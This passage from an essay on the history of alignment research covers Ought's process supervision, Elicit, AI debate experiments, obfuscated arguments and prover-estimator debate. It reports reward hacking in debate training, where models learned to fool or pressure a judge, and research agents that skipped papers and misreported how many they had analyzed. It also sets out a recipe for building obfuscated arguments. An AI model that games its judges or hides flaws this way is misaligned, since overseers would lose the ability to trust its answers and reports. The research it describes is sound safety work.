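The staff acknowledged that what helped users most might teach nothing about alignment, and that the best fix for a fault in the product might be a bigger model. They also worried about splitting up tasks that didn't need it. They said that even in 2022, models were barely good enough to stand in for crowd workers, which limited what Ought could learn from them.

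### Supervise process, not outcomes

Ought also revised its argument for why its work would make AI safer, which Stuhlmüller and his colleague Jungwon Byun set out in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* in April 2022. Developers usually train a model on outcomes, adjusting all of its parts together until the final results score well. Under process supervision, they divide the work into steps that people can understand, and train or check each step on whether it does its own job.

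Ought (2022) used MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, to show why training a system's parts together is a problem. MuZero has three networks, one of which looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But all three are trained together to win, so the apparent game model need not represent anything a person would recognize. Ought contrasted this with the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, although they had never seen a similar telescope deployed.

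The argument for process supervision is that it makes AI systems more useful and safer. Nobody can wait thirty years to score a thirty-year forecast, and the results of much policy and alignment research also take too long to arrive. A system trained on outcomes will therefore get better at holding people's attention or persuading them, where feedback is quick, and lag behind on the questions that matter most. The safety argument is that a system has much less incentive to game its evaluations if developers build it from parts whose roles they understand and never train the whole on a final score.

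At the question session, somebody asked what such a part would actually do. Ought's staff took the example "Was this a double-blind study?", which asks whether both the participants and the researchers in a trial were unaware of who was getting the real treatment. They split it roughly as follows:

- Were the participants blinded?
  - Was there a placebo?
    - Which paragraphs are about placebos?
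      - Does this paragraph state that there was one?
  - Did participants know whether they were getting it?
- Were the researchers blinded?

At the lowest level, a model gets one paragraph and one question. It might reply with a confidence level and point to the most relevant phrases, which a person can check in seconds.

This is still factored cognition. Ought said the fundamental problem in building a process-based system was breaking long tasks into short ones that are meaningful on their own. Distillation discards the tree of subquestions, but Ought wanted to keep it in the finished system so that people could inspect it for each answer.

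Ought admitted that, on any single metric, "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training" than by keeping the tree, because a developer can start from a sensible division of the task and then tune all the parts together. Once tuned this way, the parts soon lose their separate meanings. In image recognition and language processing, networks trained as a whole had already replaced structured systems. Ought hoped that most systems would still be largely process-based when AI became powerful enough to transform the world, though it did not think process supervision had to win everywhere. It also hoped that early trouble with other systems would persuade people to switch for high-stakes uses, which would be possible only if somebody had already learned how to build process-based systems.

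Others used the phrase for their own methods. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, for example, reported better results in mathematics from feedback on each step than from feedback on the final answer alone.

### Iterated decomposition

The fullest public test of Ought's approach came in January 2023. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought improved Elicit's answers to questions about scientific papers. A developer starts with a simple breakdown of the task into steps, runs it on papers for which experts have written correct answers, and looks for the step that went wrong. The developer then repairs that step, by splitting it further or changing the model's input, and runs the program again. To make faulty steps easier to find, Ought built ICE, a tool that displays every call to the language model with its input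 and output.

In Elicit's existing method, a small ranking model chose the most relevant paragraph in a paper, and a larger language model answered from that paragraph alone. The table compares this method with the best version Ought reached, on test papers the developers had held back.

| Task | Answers tested | Existing method | After iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did this medical trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
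| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each experiment compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did each group stick to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

Splitting questions into subquestions explains only some of these large gains. For the placebo question, Ought combined two approaches. The first followed the steps of a careful reader: list the groups in the trial, describe each one, check whether any of them received a placebo, and check whether participants could tell which group they were in. The second was to check whether each paragraph showed that there was a placebo, then pool the answers. Almost all the improvement came from the second approach. Whenever the first approach identified a likely placebo group, it also found that participants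 might have been able to tell which group they were in, and its final answer was that the matter was unclear.

An even simpler method, a short list of rules that searched the text for words such as "placebo" and "open-label", was right 94 percent of the time, nearly matching the final program. But it got only 10 percent of the placebo descriptions right, and Reppert and colleagues pointed out that keywords would not help much where wording varies a lot between papers.

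On the last four tasks, the best program still had two steps. It chose paragraphs more carefully and kept several of them, and it showed the model worked examples of good answers. On the language-processing papers, better selection raised accuracy from 38 to 55 percent, and the worked examples, which don't divide a task, raised it to 69. Ought also tried a step that added missing context to paragraphs and another that discarded redundant ones, with mixed results. On the question about sticking to the treatment, each reduced accuracy from 61 to 54 percent.

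That question was also easier to score well on than it looks, because the papers gave the information for only 56 of the 135 groups. A program that always replied "not mentioned" would have been right about 59 percent of the time. The existing method scored below that 59 percent, and the final version scored about 11 points above it.

The best evidence for decomposition is a comparison with giving the model the whole paper at once. Giving it the whole paper produced a correct description of the placebo in 30 percent of cases, against 65 percent for the final program. With 20 papers, that is a difference of seven papers. The difference also depends on how poorly the models of 2022 handled long documents. Reppert and colleagues wrote that their decompositions helped mostly by getting the model to make better use of a long text, so a model that already handles long texts well might not need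 them.

Iterated amplification was originally meant for supervising work that people can't judge. None of this tested such supervision, because the supervisor was a developer who always had the correct answer. Reppert and colleagues thought that models would eventually design, check and repair the decompositions themselves. They expected outcome-based training to "crush" process supervision on performance unless better tools for this were built.

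### Doubts about the product

Some people who had followed Ought's earlier work could not see what a literature-review tool had to do with alignment. Others worried that it might do harm. One person at the August session asked why an AI that could plan its way through vague, complicated problems was not exactly what to fear. This person said that the parts might be misaligned and that the assembled system might be very effective at something its users had not intended.

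Ought's staff answered that the danger came from training an entire system on one feedback signal, which can't distinguish good intentions from a convincing pretense. Ought would use smaller models, which are less able to hide a scheme, and give them narrow tasks that developers could test thoroughly. The staff didn't argue that Elicit was safe because it only gave advice, since they saw little difference between advice and action once an AI was capable enough. Their answer is reasonable for the individual parts but weaker for the assembled system, because parts that each do their job can still combine to produce something nobody wanted, a gap that the alignment induction also has.

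A commenter on another forum post asked whether Ought had considered putting less effort into a widely used product and more into designing safe systems. The commenter also worried that better planning tools would help careless people as much as careful ones. Ought replied that if Elicit was useful enough to speed up AI development noticeably, it should also be very useful for safety research, and that Ought would favor safety researchers when choosing whom to work with. It conceded that it was not yet doing this very well. It added that, as a nonprofit, it had no obligation to make a commercially successful product.

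### The spin-off

That last assurance held for about a year, until Ought sold its intellectual property to a new company, also called Elicit, in September 2023. Most of Ought's staff moved there. The board approved the sale because a company could raise the money to grow. The board's members were Paul Christiano, who invented iterated amplification; Owain Evans, a leader of Ought's experiments; and Owen Cotton-Barratt. None of them had a conflict of interest in the new company, according to Ought, and they took advice from nonprofit lawyers and commissioned an independent valuation.

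Elicit raised $9 million in its first round and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal commitment to a public purpose. Ought kept a stake in it. The board expected Ought to do very little for the next few years but said it might resume work if Elicit returned profits.

Elicit continued to make the safety argument. In October 2023, it said it would build on Ought's factored cognition work and that it preferred systems made of bounded parts to large black boxes. In January 2025, as reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning were becoming prominent, Elicit's *Against RL* called that kind of training at best an intermediate step towards safe superintelligence and at worst a dangerous dead end. But it accepted that any alternative would need a way to turn more computation into better answers, and it had no such method to offer yet.

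Commercial pressure has affected Elicit's choice of tasks. By April 2026 the company was concentrating on health economics, where drug companies estimate whether a treatment is worth its cost. Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026) acknowledged that this work is largely about persuading authorities and is not the most central field for managing the arrival of advanced AI. It also said that the company couldn't start with problems that had little potential to bring in revenue. In 2022 Ought's staff had guessed that a for-profit would find it harder to balance research against the product.

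### How much decomposition remains

Elicit still splits up tasks explicitly, but who does the splitting depends on the product. Its tool for systematic reviews follows a standard sequence that people designed long before language models existed: search for papers, screen them, extract data from those that pass, and write a synthesis. Elicit launched a new version in May 2026 that can screen up to 40,000 papers and records a reason and a supporting quotation for each decision.

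The newer Research Agent is more flexible. Elicit began rebuilding its software around agents in spring 2025 and released the first ones in beta that December. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a June 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Stuhlmüller and Byun explained that the agent writes a short program in a language the company designed. A model thus decides how to divide the work, as Ought had hoped one eventually would. The program might use other models to screen ten thousand papers and then extract the same data from each one that passes. Ordinary software runs the program, so the 9,999th paper goes through the same steps as the fifth.

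As an example of why this still matters, Stuhlmüller said that he and his colleagues had asked several research agents, including Claude and ChatGPT, to analyze about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When asked afterwards how many papers they had analyzed, models reported that they had not done all 100. He also described a search about a friend's cancer that left about 5,000 relevant papers, and he doubted that a model could reason coherently about all of them at once. Decomposition helped models in 2022 because they struggled to read one paper, and by 2026 they had the same difficulty with whole literatures.

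The components, however, no longer resemble those in Ought's 2022 safety case, which relied on small models in which little could be hidden. Elicit now builds on the most capable models available, and Stuhlmüller said their developers train them on outcomes. Elicit's programs make these models follow a procedure, which guards against skipped work and makes errors easier to find but doesn't change what the models learned in training. Stuhlmüller said it was still an open question how much of the solution lay in checking the process and how much in checking the output.

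### Evidence against factored cognition, or against testing it on people?

Ought's turn to Elicit is only weak evidence against factored cognition. Ought complained that its experiments with people were hard to interpret, and it then based its only project on decomposition. It would be unlikely to have done that if it had concluded that hard questions can't be broken into smaller ones.

If splitting helped on nearly all hard questions, as iterated amplification requires, Ought should not have found it so difficult to choose a task that would show it. The difficulty could mean that some tasks split well and many do not, or that small groups of people are bad at this kind of work, and we can't tell from the experiments which explanation is right.

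Elicit's later success doesn't settle the matter either. A company picks tasks it can do well, and literature reviews are unusually easy to divide because the evidence already comes in separate papers. Elicit's answers have improved since 2022, but the models that write them have improved too. In August 2026 Elicit reported that its agent covered 76.7 percent of the key considerations in a set of drug-development decisions, compared with 68.8 percent for Claude Opus 5. Elicit designed that benchmark, and its agent also had reasoning guidance and specialized data sources, so the difference can't be credited to decomposition alone.

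Stuhlmüller has become more cautious about harder questions. He told The Cognitive Revolution that checking particular properties of a complicated answer, such as whether its claims are consistent, was fairly tractable. Reducing something like a company's strategy entirely to parts that can each be formally verified was "a much rougher prospect", though perhaps not impossible. He was also more pessimistic about using such checks as a reward in training, because a model would optimize against any weakness in them. Iterated amplification requires training on the judgments of a decomposed system, which Elicit was not attempting.

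## Arguments too large to check, and the work on debate that followed

Ought wanted people to be able to inspect every step behind an answer. That works for dozens of steps, and perhaps for thousands with good software, but iterated amplification and debate were meant for arguments far larger than anyone could read. Their designers hoped a judge could trust such an argument after looking at a tiny part of it. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, then both at OpenAI, found a serious problem with this idea, and much of the theoretical work on debate since then has tried to avoid it.

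### Judging a tree by one path

Barnes explained the hope behind debate to Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, in 2021. One debater has a large tree of claims in mind, in which each claim rests on the ones below it. The other debater looks for a flaw and steers the judge to it, as in the 2018 proposal. If the claim they reach holds up, the judge can conclude that the whole tree is sound, because an opponent who wanted to win would have led the judge to any flaw. When each claim splits in two, a tree with a million claims at the bottom is only twenty levels deep, so the judge follows twenty steps and checks one claim.

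This works only if the opponent can find the flaw.

### Debates about physics

In the OpenAI experiments, people played the part of the models. Debaters who knew a good deal of physics argued about physics problems in front of judges who did not. The first judges, hired online, were often inattentive, so the team began to accept only people who answered five out of five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Debaters tried to win by any means the rules allowed. When a dishonest debater found a trick that worked, the team changed the rules. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, listed several of these changes:

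| Trick | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Avoid precise answers and steer away from weak points | Debaters state separate claims, and one disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round |
| Make true claims that mislead when taken together | The opponent can start a debate about whether the claims support the answer |
| Use a vague phrase and decide later what it meant | The opponent can question a copy of the debater, saved when the statement was made |
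| Keep returning to the same question | A debater has to pay a little of their score to choose where the debate goes next |

The third change, called cross-examination, suits models better than people because it involves questioning a saved copy of a debater from an earlier point in the debate. The team could not copy a human debater, so a teammate who had read only up to that point answered instead.

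None of these rules stopped one other trick, which Barnes and Christiano called the obfuscated argument: a long argument for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which. The honest debater may be certain that the conclusion is false, but can only tell the judge that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

### A recipe for an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano gave a general method for building these arguments:

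1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the claim would really help your case if the judge assumed it, and that an honest debater might plausibly make it.
4. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies your answer.
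5. Defend each of those two points in the same way.

In formal logic, a dishonest debater can follow an exact recipe for hiding an error. Suppose F is false and A has an even chance of being true. The debater claims both "A" and "A implies F". If A is false, the first claim is false, and if A is true, the second is. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which claim to attack. The dishonest debater then splits each claim the same way, using new statements that also have an even chance of being true. After twenty rounds there are 1,048,576 claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

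Another example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes and chosen to be hard to factor. The question is whether it has any prime factors. The honest debater runs a quick test that shows the number is not prime, and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater claims that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it, choosing X so that both claims seem about equally likely. Both debaters know that at least one claim is false, but if the honest debater could reliably say which, they could keep narrowing the range until they had factored RSA-2048. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that some step in the honest proof must be wrong but that it is hard to say which.

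Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate. The honest debater could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence for the proof than for the other argument. They thought the physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Honest physics arguments could also be long, and every one of their many steps had to hold. Two honest trees had about 30 claims each with less than half of each tree written out. The largest disagreement at the bottom was between roughly 100 percent and 96 percent, and a judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident to favor the honest side.

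Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play in a debate might take more computation than any debater has. Barnes and Christiano then found that people could create such situations in ordinary language and, as far as they could tell, for every physics question in the study. But Barnes said in reply to a reader that the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments.

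### Small arguments and robust arguments

If the opponent can't point to the flaw, the judge can only check steps at random, and the cost then depends on how many flaws there are. When a share *f* of the steps is wrong, *n* random checks miss all of the flaws with probability of about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a 90 percent chance of finding at least one flaw in an argument with a million steps, the judge needs roughly this many checks:

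| Flawed steps in a million | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 900,000 |
| 10 | 206,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,300 |
| 10,000 | 230 |
| 100,000 | 22 |

Debate saves almost no checking when an argument has a single flaw, but if a tenth of the steps are flawed, 22 checks are enough, even for an argument with a billion steps. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted with arguments that are small enough to search and with robust arguments, whose conclusions hold unless many of their steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either type.

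### From NEXP down to MA

The same problem shows up in the theory. In 2018, Irving and colleagues showed that debate lets a judge with only polynomial time settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. A polynomial amount of time or memory grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question. Cross-examination extended the result to NEXP, the class of problems in which a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can therefore always find the flaw in an argument.

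Researchers hoped that real models, despite their limited computing power, would have learned compact ways of thinking about a problem and could use them to navigate an argument that would be exponentially large in human terms. Barnes and Christiano came to see this as too optimistic. If the debaters are also restricted to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the much smaller class MA, short for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin writes out a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur, who may use random numbers, checks it in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Somebody must therefore be able to write out the entire argument, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could then read it all, with no need for a debate.

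The restriction matters in practice because experts are often right to be 90 percent confident in an answer even when they can't write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Some of their confidence comes from having seen many similar cases. Barnes and Christiano were already looking for other ways to trust knowledge that a model has learned from data.

Amplification has the same limit. Barnes told a reader that the counterpart of an obfuscated argument in iterated amplification is a decomposition that includes questions whose answers the model can't work out. Suppose an amplified system has to decide whether RSA-2048 is prime, and splits the question into a million ranges where a factor might lie. For each range, a model that can't factor the number will reply that the range almost certainly contains no factor. Nearly all of these replies will be correct, but the combined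 answer, that the number is prime, will be wrong. A good decomposition would produce equally confident replies and the right answer. Nobody can always tell the two decompositions apart without expanding the whole tree of subquestions, which distillation discards.

Barnes said she would write a separate post on this. A reader later asked whether the post was still in her drafts and whether the problem was the main reason interest in iterated amplification had dropped so much in three years.

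### Why the work moved to debate anyway

If both methods had the same weakness, the discovery was no reason to prefer debate, but researchers had other reasons. Barnes told Filan that debate was much easier to test with people. An HCH tree with 30 nodes needs 30 people, since none of them may know the rest of the tree, while a debate about the same tree needs two debaters and a judge. Debate is also a game, so researchers can change its rules and study mathematically which strategies those rules reward. Barnes first became interested in debate because it seemed to capture the best anyone could hope for. She said "we're kind of screwed overall" if people can't even slightly favor the truth when two equally matched debaters argue over it.

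Debate also fits the way companies now train models. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning in which one language model judges the work of another, and they can add an opponent without asking anybody to write decompositions. In the version Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the debate happens only during training, and developers then keep only the model that gives the first answer.

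Irving has worked on debate longest. He worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and then DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. In June 2026 he and colleagues from AISI and the research group Timaeus announced a nonprofit, Sequent, to work on alignment methods that would justify more confidence. Two weeks later he said in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that it would be called Resolution instead, because a friend's startup was already using the name Sequent. It has $160 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

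Barnes had already stopped working on debate when she spoke to Filan in 2021. She later founded METR, which measures what AI systems can do, but she has continued to comment on debate research.

### Tests with human judges

The next experiments tested the simpler question of whether hearing both sides helps a judge at all, and the early results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers argued for a right or a wrong answer to a question about a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words. They had at most 500 characters for each argument and picked short quotations from the story to support it. 194 online workers had 90 seconds each to choose between two answers. They did best when they saw the story and the quotations but not the arguments, and worst when they saw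 only the story.

The arguments may have failed to help because they didn't respond to each other. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments, gave judges five minutes, and kept only the better half of the judges from a pilot. Judges without arguments were right 74.8 percent of the time. Those who read the arguments were right 72.8 percent of the time, and 72.2 percent after also reading the counter-arguments. The differences weren't statistically significant.

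These are weak tests of the original proposal. The judges could read the story themselves, so they needed the debaters less, and the debaters could not challenge each other over several rounds until the dispute narrowed to something the judge could check. Later experiments hid the story from the judge. In the usual setup, described in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters can show the judge verified quotations from it. Researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong one.

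Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that, with the story hidden from the judge, debate beat consultancy when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, tried tasks where the debaters had no information that the judge lacked. Debate still beat consultancy, but it did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone.

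Those results can be reconciled by what the judge could see. If the story is hidden from the judge, a debater can supply facts by quoting it, and an opponent makes it harder to leave out the important ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the errors in the human consultancies came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. If nothing is hidden, debaters can contribute only better reasoning, and in 2024 they often had little to offer. Consultancy is also easy to beat, since the consultant is lying half the time.

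In 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied how capable the participants need to be by running debates about code, logic and mathematics for *When does debate help a weak judge?* They found that debate improved on consultancy once the judge was above a certain level of ability, and that it helped when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can overcome false beliefs. In five experiments, 507 people acted as judges, choosing between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, such as supersonic airliners. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the statements in three turns each, of at most 100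 words. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

This is more encouraging than the 2022 findings, but random guessing would have scored 50 percent, so more than half of the improvement only brought the judges up to chance. Groups of judges who combined their answers by weighted voting did better, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Barnes has argued that such experiments should aim for correct answers with very high reliability rather than a statistically significant gain over a baseline, and none of these results comes close to that reliability.

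Carro and colleagues found no consistent benefit when other models were the judges. Without induced beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79 percent, though that drop was not quite statistically significant.

### Training models to debate

Most of those experiments had existing models argue, but Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a training method. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to show that training models to win makes the judge more accurate.

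The most informative test so far came from Google DeepMind in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition mathematics with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. In the debate version, the model in training wrote a solution as "Alice" and then argued as "Bob" that the solution was wrong. The judge then decided whether Alice's answer was correct. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

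Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. With Bob, her accuracy reached a higher level and stayed there.

| What the model was trained on | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict on Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdict after Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| The known right answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge's verdicts and the true answers. The gain of two percentage points is small, but Kenton and colleagues thought it mattered more that accuracy did not fall afterwards. On tasks without known answers, developers can't see when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training. A weaker judge was easier to fool, but an extra round of debate made up for that.

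However, Bob also learned to manipulate the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton wrote that his criticisms pointed out real mistakes, but were also full of bold type, capital letters and announcements of catastrophic flaws. In early runs he wrote at great length and won almost every time, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Training worked only after the researchers limited his criticisms to 150 words. The limit keeps Bob from overwhelming the judge, but it could also prevent him from explaining a subtle flaw, which may take more words.

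Others have seen similar behavior. Wells and colleagues, also in 2026, found that solutions became more accurate during debate training, but the critic learned to win with baseless objections. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* simulated training by generating many answers and picking the ones the judge liked best. Adding rounds of debate made the judge harder to fool, but optimizing the critic as well as the first debater added little. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the concern that a debater can frame true evidence so that the judge verifies the right fact but still draws the conclusion the debater wanted.

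Developers don't seem to rely on debate yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using a method of this type in production.

The training experiments also provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments, because a judge can read the whole solution to a competition problem and Bob never has to find one bad step among a million. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still described the problem as an active area of research. Most of the progress on it has been theoretical.

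### Doubly-efficient debate

One way to prevent obfuscation is to require the debaters to write everything down. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and a colleague developed this idea into doubly-efficient debate, in which neither the honest debater nor the human judge has to do too much work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the example of reviewing research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to find the studies, discard those with clear flaws, and combine the rest statistically. Some steps, such as deciding whether a flaw is clear, require human judgment.

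Debater A writes out every step of the review, including a prediction of what a person would say wherever judgment is needed. Debater B points to one step it claims is wrong. A person checks that step, and the result decides the debate. If A has lied, the transcript must contain a bad step, and B can find it by going through the same steps. The honest debater does little more work than the review itself requires, however much computation the dishonest one uses. The number of human judgments stays constant no matter how long the review is.

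Every step has to be one that a person could judge, but a model may have learned shortcuts that people can't follow. Suppose it solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which would take 1,000 human-readable steps to justify. The full transcript then has a million steps. If A writes only the model's own 1,000 steps and expands just the one that B disputes, the total falls to 2,000, but this brings back the obfuscated argument. One of A's 1,000 answers can be wrong without either debater knowing which, so B doesn't know which step to dispute.

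The post also discusses a possible remedy. When A relies on subproblems that might be unsolvable, B can challenge A to solve a similar one in which B has secretly planted a solution. If A fails, the judge has reason to doubt that A knew the other answers. This works for only some problems.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removed the requirement that the opponent find the flaw. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) used the new protocol to outline how a developer might argue that a system is safe.

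Alice, the prover, defends an answer and divides it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim where she thinks Bob is wrong, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim further. A person judges the last claim. In each round, Alice earns a reward if Bob's new estimates contradict his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they contradict it in the other direction. The stakes rise each round.

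An obfuscated argument might have ten subclaims, one of them false, with neither player knowing which. Bob can say that each has a 10 percent chance of being false. Alice picks one, and it is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 points. If she does this again at the next level, he will be off by about 1 point. More generally, Alice benefits from lying only if she can tell whether Bob's estimates are too high or too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find estimates that, on average, Alice can't distinguish from the truth.

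The protocol also requires Alice's argument to be stable, so that she can win when she is honest. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the main answer is then wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. For example, Alice might say a drug works because most published studies support it, when two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, one-sixth of all the studies would have to change sides, which is a quarter of those in favor, so ρ is 4. If Bob's probability for the main claim is 60 percentage points too low, his estimates for the studies can be consistent with it only if at least one of them is off by 15 points or more. Alice can follow that error down to the level where a person checks it.

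Now suppose that the main claim depends on 1,000 subclaims that must all be true. Then ρ is 1,000, and Bob can spread the same 60-point error across them so that each is off by only 0.06 points. This leaves Alice almost nothing to pursue, so she can lose even though she is right and knows every answer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two main results:

- If Alice can find a stable argument and knows the answers to its subclaims, she can secure a positive reward by being honest, no matter how much computing power Bob has.
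- If she lies, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her reward close to zero on average, even when her argument is unstable. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but not unboundedly more.

When suitable arguments exist, a successfully trained Alice answers nearly all questions correctly. When they don't exist, the protocol rejects her argument, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where *q* is the number of subclaims per step. With ten subclaims that factor is more than a billion, so each step must have only a few.

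The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using each subclaim's probability given the others, but the proof needed each subclaim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the mistake, and are listed as authors on the July 2026 version.

The protocol has barely been tried in practice. In 2026, Guan and Hou trained language models to play it with reinforcement learning. They reported in *When Debate Fails* that the incentives had problems even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

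### Barnes's doubts

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but thought it should not change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading. Her original concern was that a judge can't distinguish certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge could already avoid being misled by rejecting any argument that might be obfuscated, but would then reject many true conclusions too. Prover-estimator debate handles unstable arguments in much the same way, and Barnes did not think it solved the examples in her 2020 post.

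The researchers at AISI partly agreed. They said the paper offers one route to stability and leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments. They had shown that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, as in the drug studies example. But a judge would have to know that the evidence was independent, and they could not yet say how often that would be possible. They asked whether she also worried that Bob's strategy would take too much effort in practice. They still saw progress in the proof that Bob can resist a dishonest argument with effort comparable to Alice's, because in earlier recursive debates he might have needed exponentially more.

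Barnes's objection seems right for the arguments that most worried her, such as long proofs or plans in which every step has to work. The AISI researchers' reply is stronger for questions that people settle by weighing evidence, as in much of medicine and social science. Neither side had data on which type is more common among the questions that matter for overseeing advanced AI. Both wanted experiments to find out, with well-trained judges and test questions designed to invite obfuscation. The AISI researchers thought experiments since 2020 had mostly been too small to detect the problem.

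### A limit on every protocol of this kind

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer, simpler protocol with stronger guarantees, but it also shows why the remaining problem is hard. Bob can respond to Alice's subclaims by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he can calculate from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

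Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the drug studies support her, when in fact most do not. At least one-sixth of all her claims about the studies must then be false. Bob samples only from the studies she says support her, so each pick has at least a one in four chance of being a false claim. If the argument has three levels, and each claim rests on 99 subclaims with the same two-thirds margin, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. Bob still has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching the lie in a single run of the debate, and a 90% chance over 147 runs. If Alice instead says that only 50 of 99 studies support her, a single false claim could overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be certain of finding it.

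In this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for each player whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every individual question. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, and the guarantee holds only on average. Both protocols cover the same set of problems.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that the debaters can ask for a person's verdict on a claim but can't rely on any pattern in how the person reaches it. If the best available argument has *d* levels with stability ρ at each, finding a flaw takes on the order of ρᵈ queries. When every step in the argument must hold, ρ equals the number of subclaims per step, so ρᵈ is the size of the entire tree. For those arguments, Barnes and Christiano's pessimism in 2020 was justified, and better rules alone won't help. Li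 and colleagues conclude that further progress will require assumptions about the structure of human judgment, which earlier theoretical work on debate had avoided.

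## Knowledge that no decomposition reaches, and the move to eliciting latent knowledge

Every debate protocol starts from an argument that somebody can state, but by 2020 Christiano was worried about knowledge that comes without one. A model that has learned from an enormous amount of data may be right about something even though no one, including the model, can explain why, which leaves no argument to split into smaller questions. Over the next eighteen months this worry led him from iterated amplification to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to train a model to report what it knows rather than what its overseer would believe.

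### Accessible and inaccessible facts

In mid-2020 Christiano divided the facts a model might know into accessible and inaccessible ones. A fact is accessible if someone can check it, using other accessible facts where necessary, or if a model trained on checkable facts also reports it correctly. For example, a model trained to predict one day ahead might also predict correctly a month ahead. All other facts are inaccessible.

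His main example was a model that predicts what a woman named Alice will say next. Developers can compare every prediction with what she says. To predict her well, the model probably builds up some representation of her thoughts, but nobody can check a report about those, and nothing in the training would lead the model to produce one. He gave many other pairs of this kind:

| Accessible | Inaccessible |
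|---|---|
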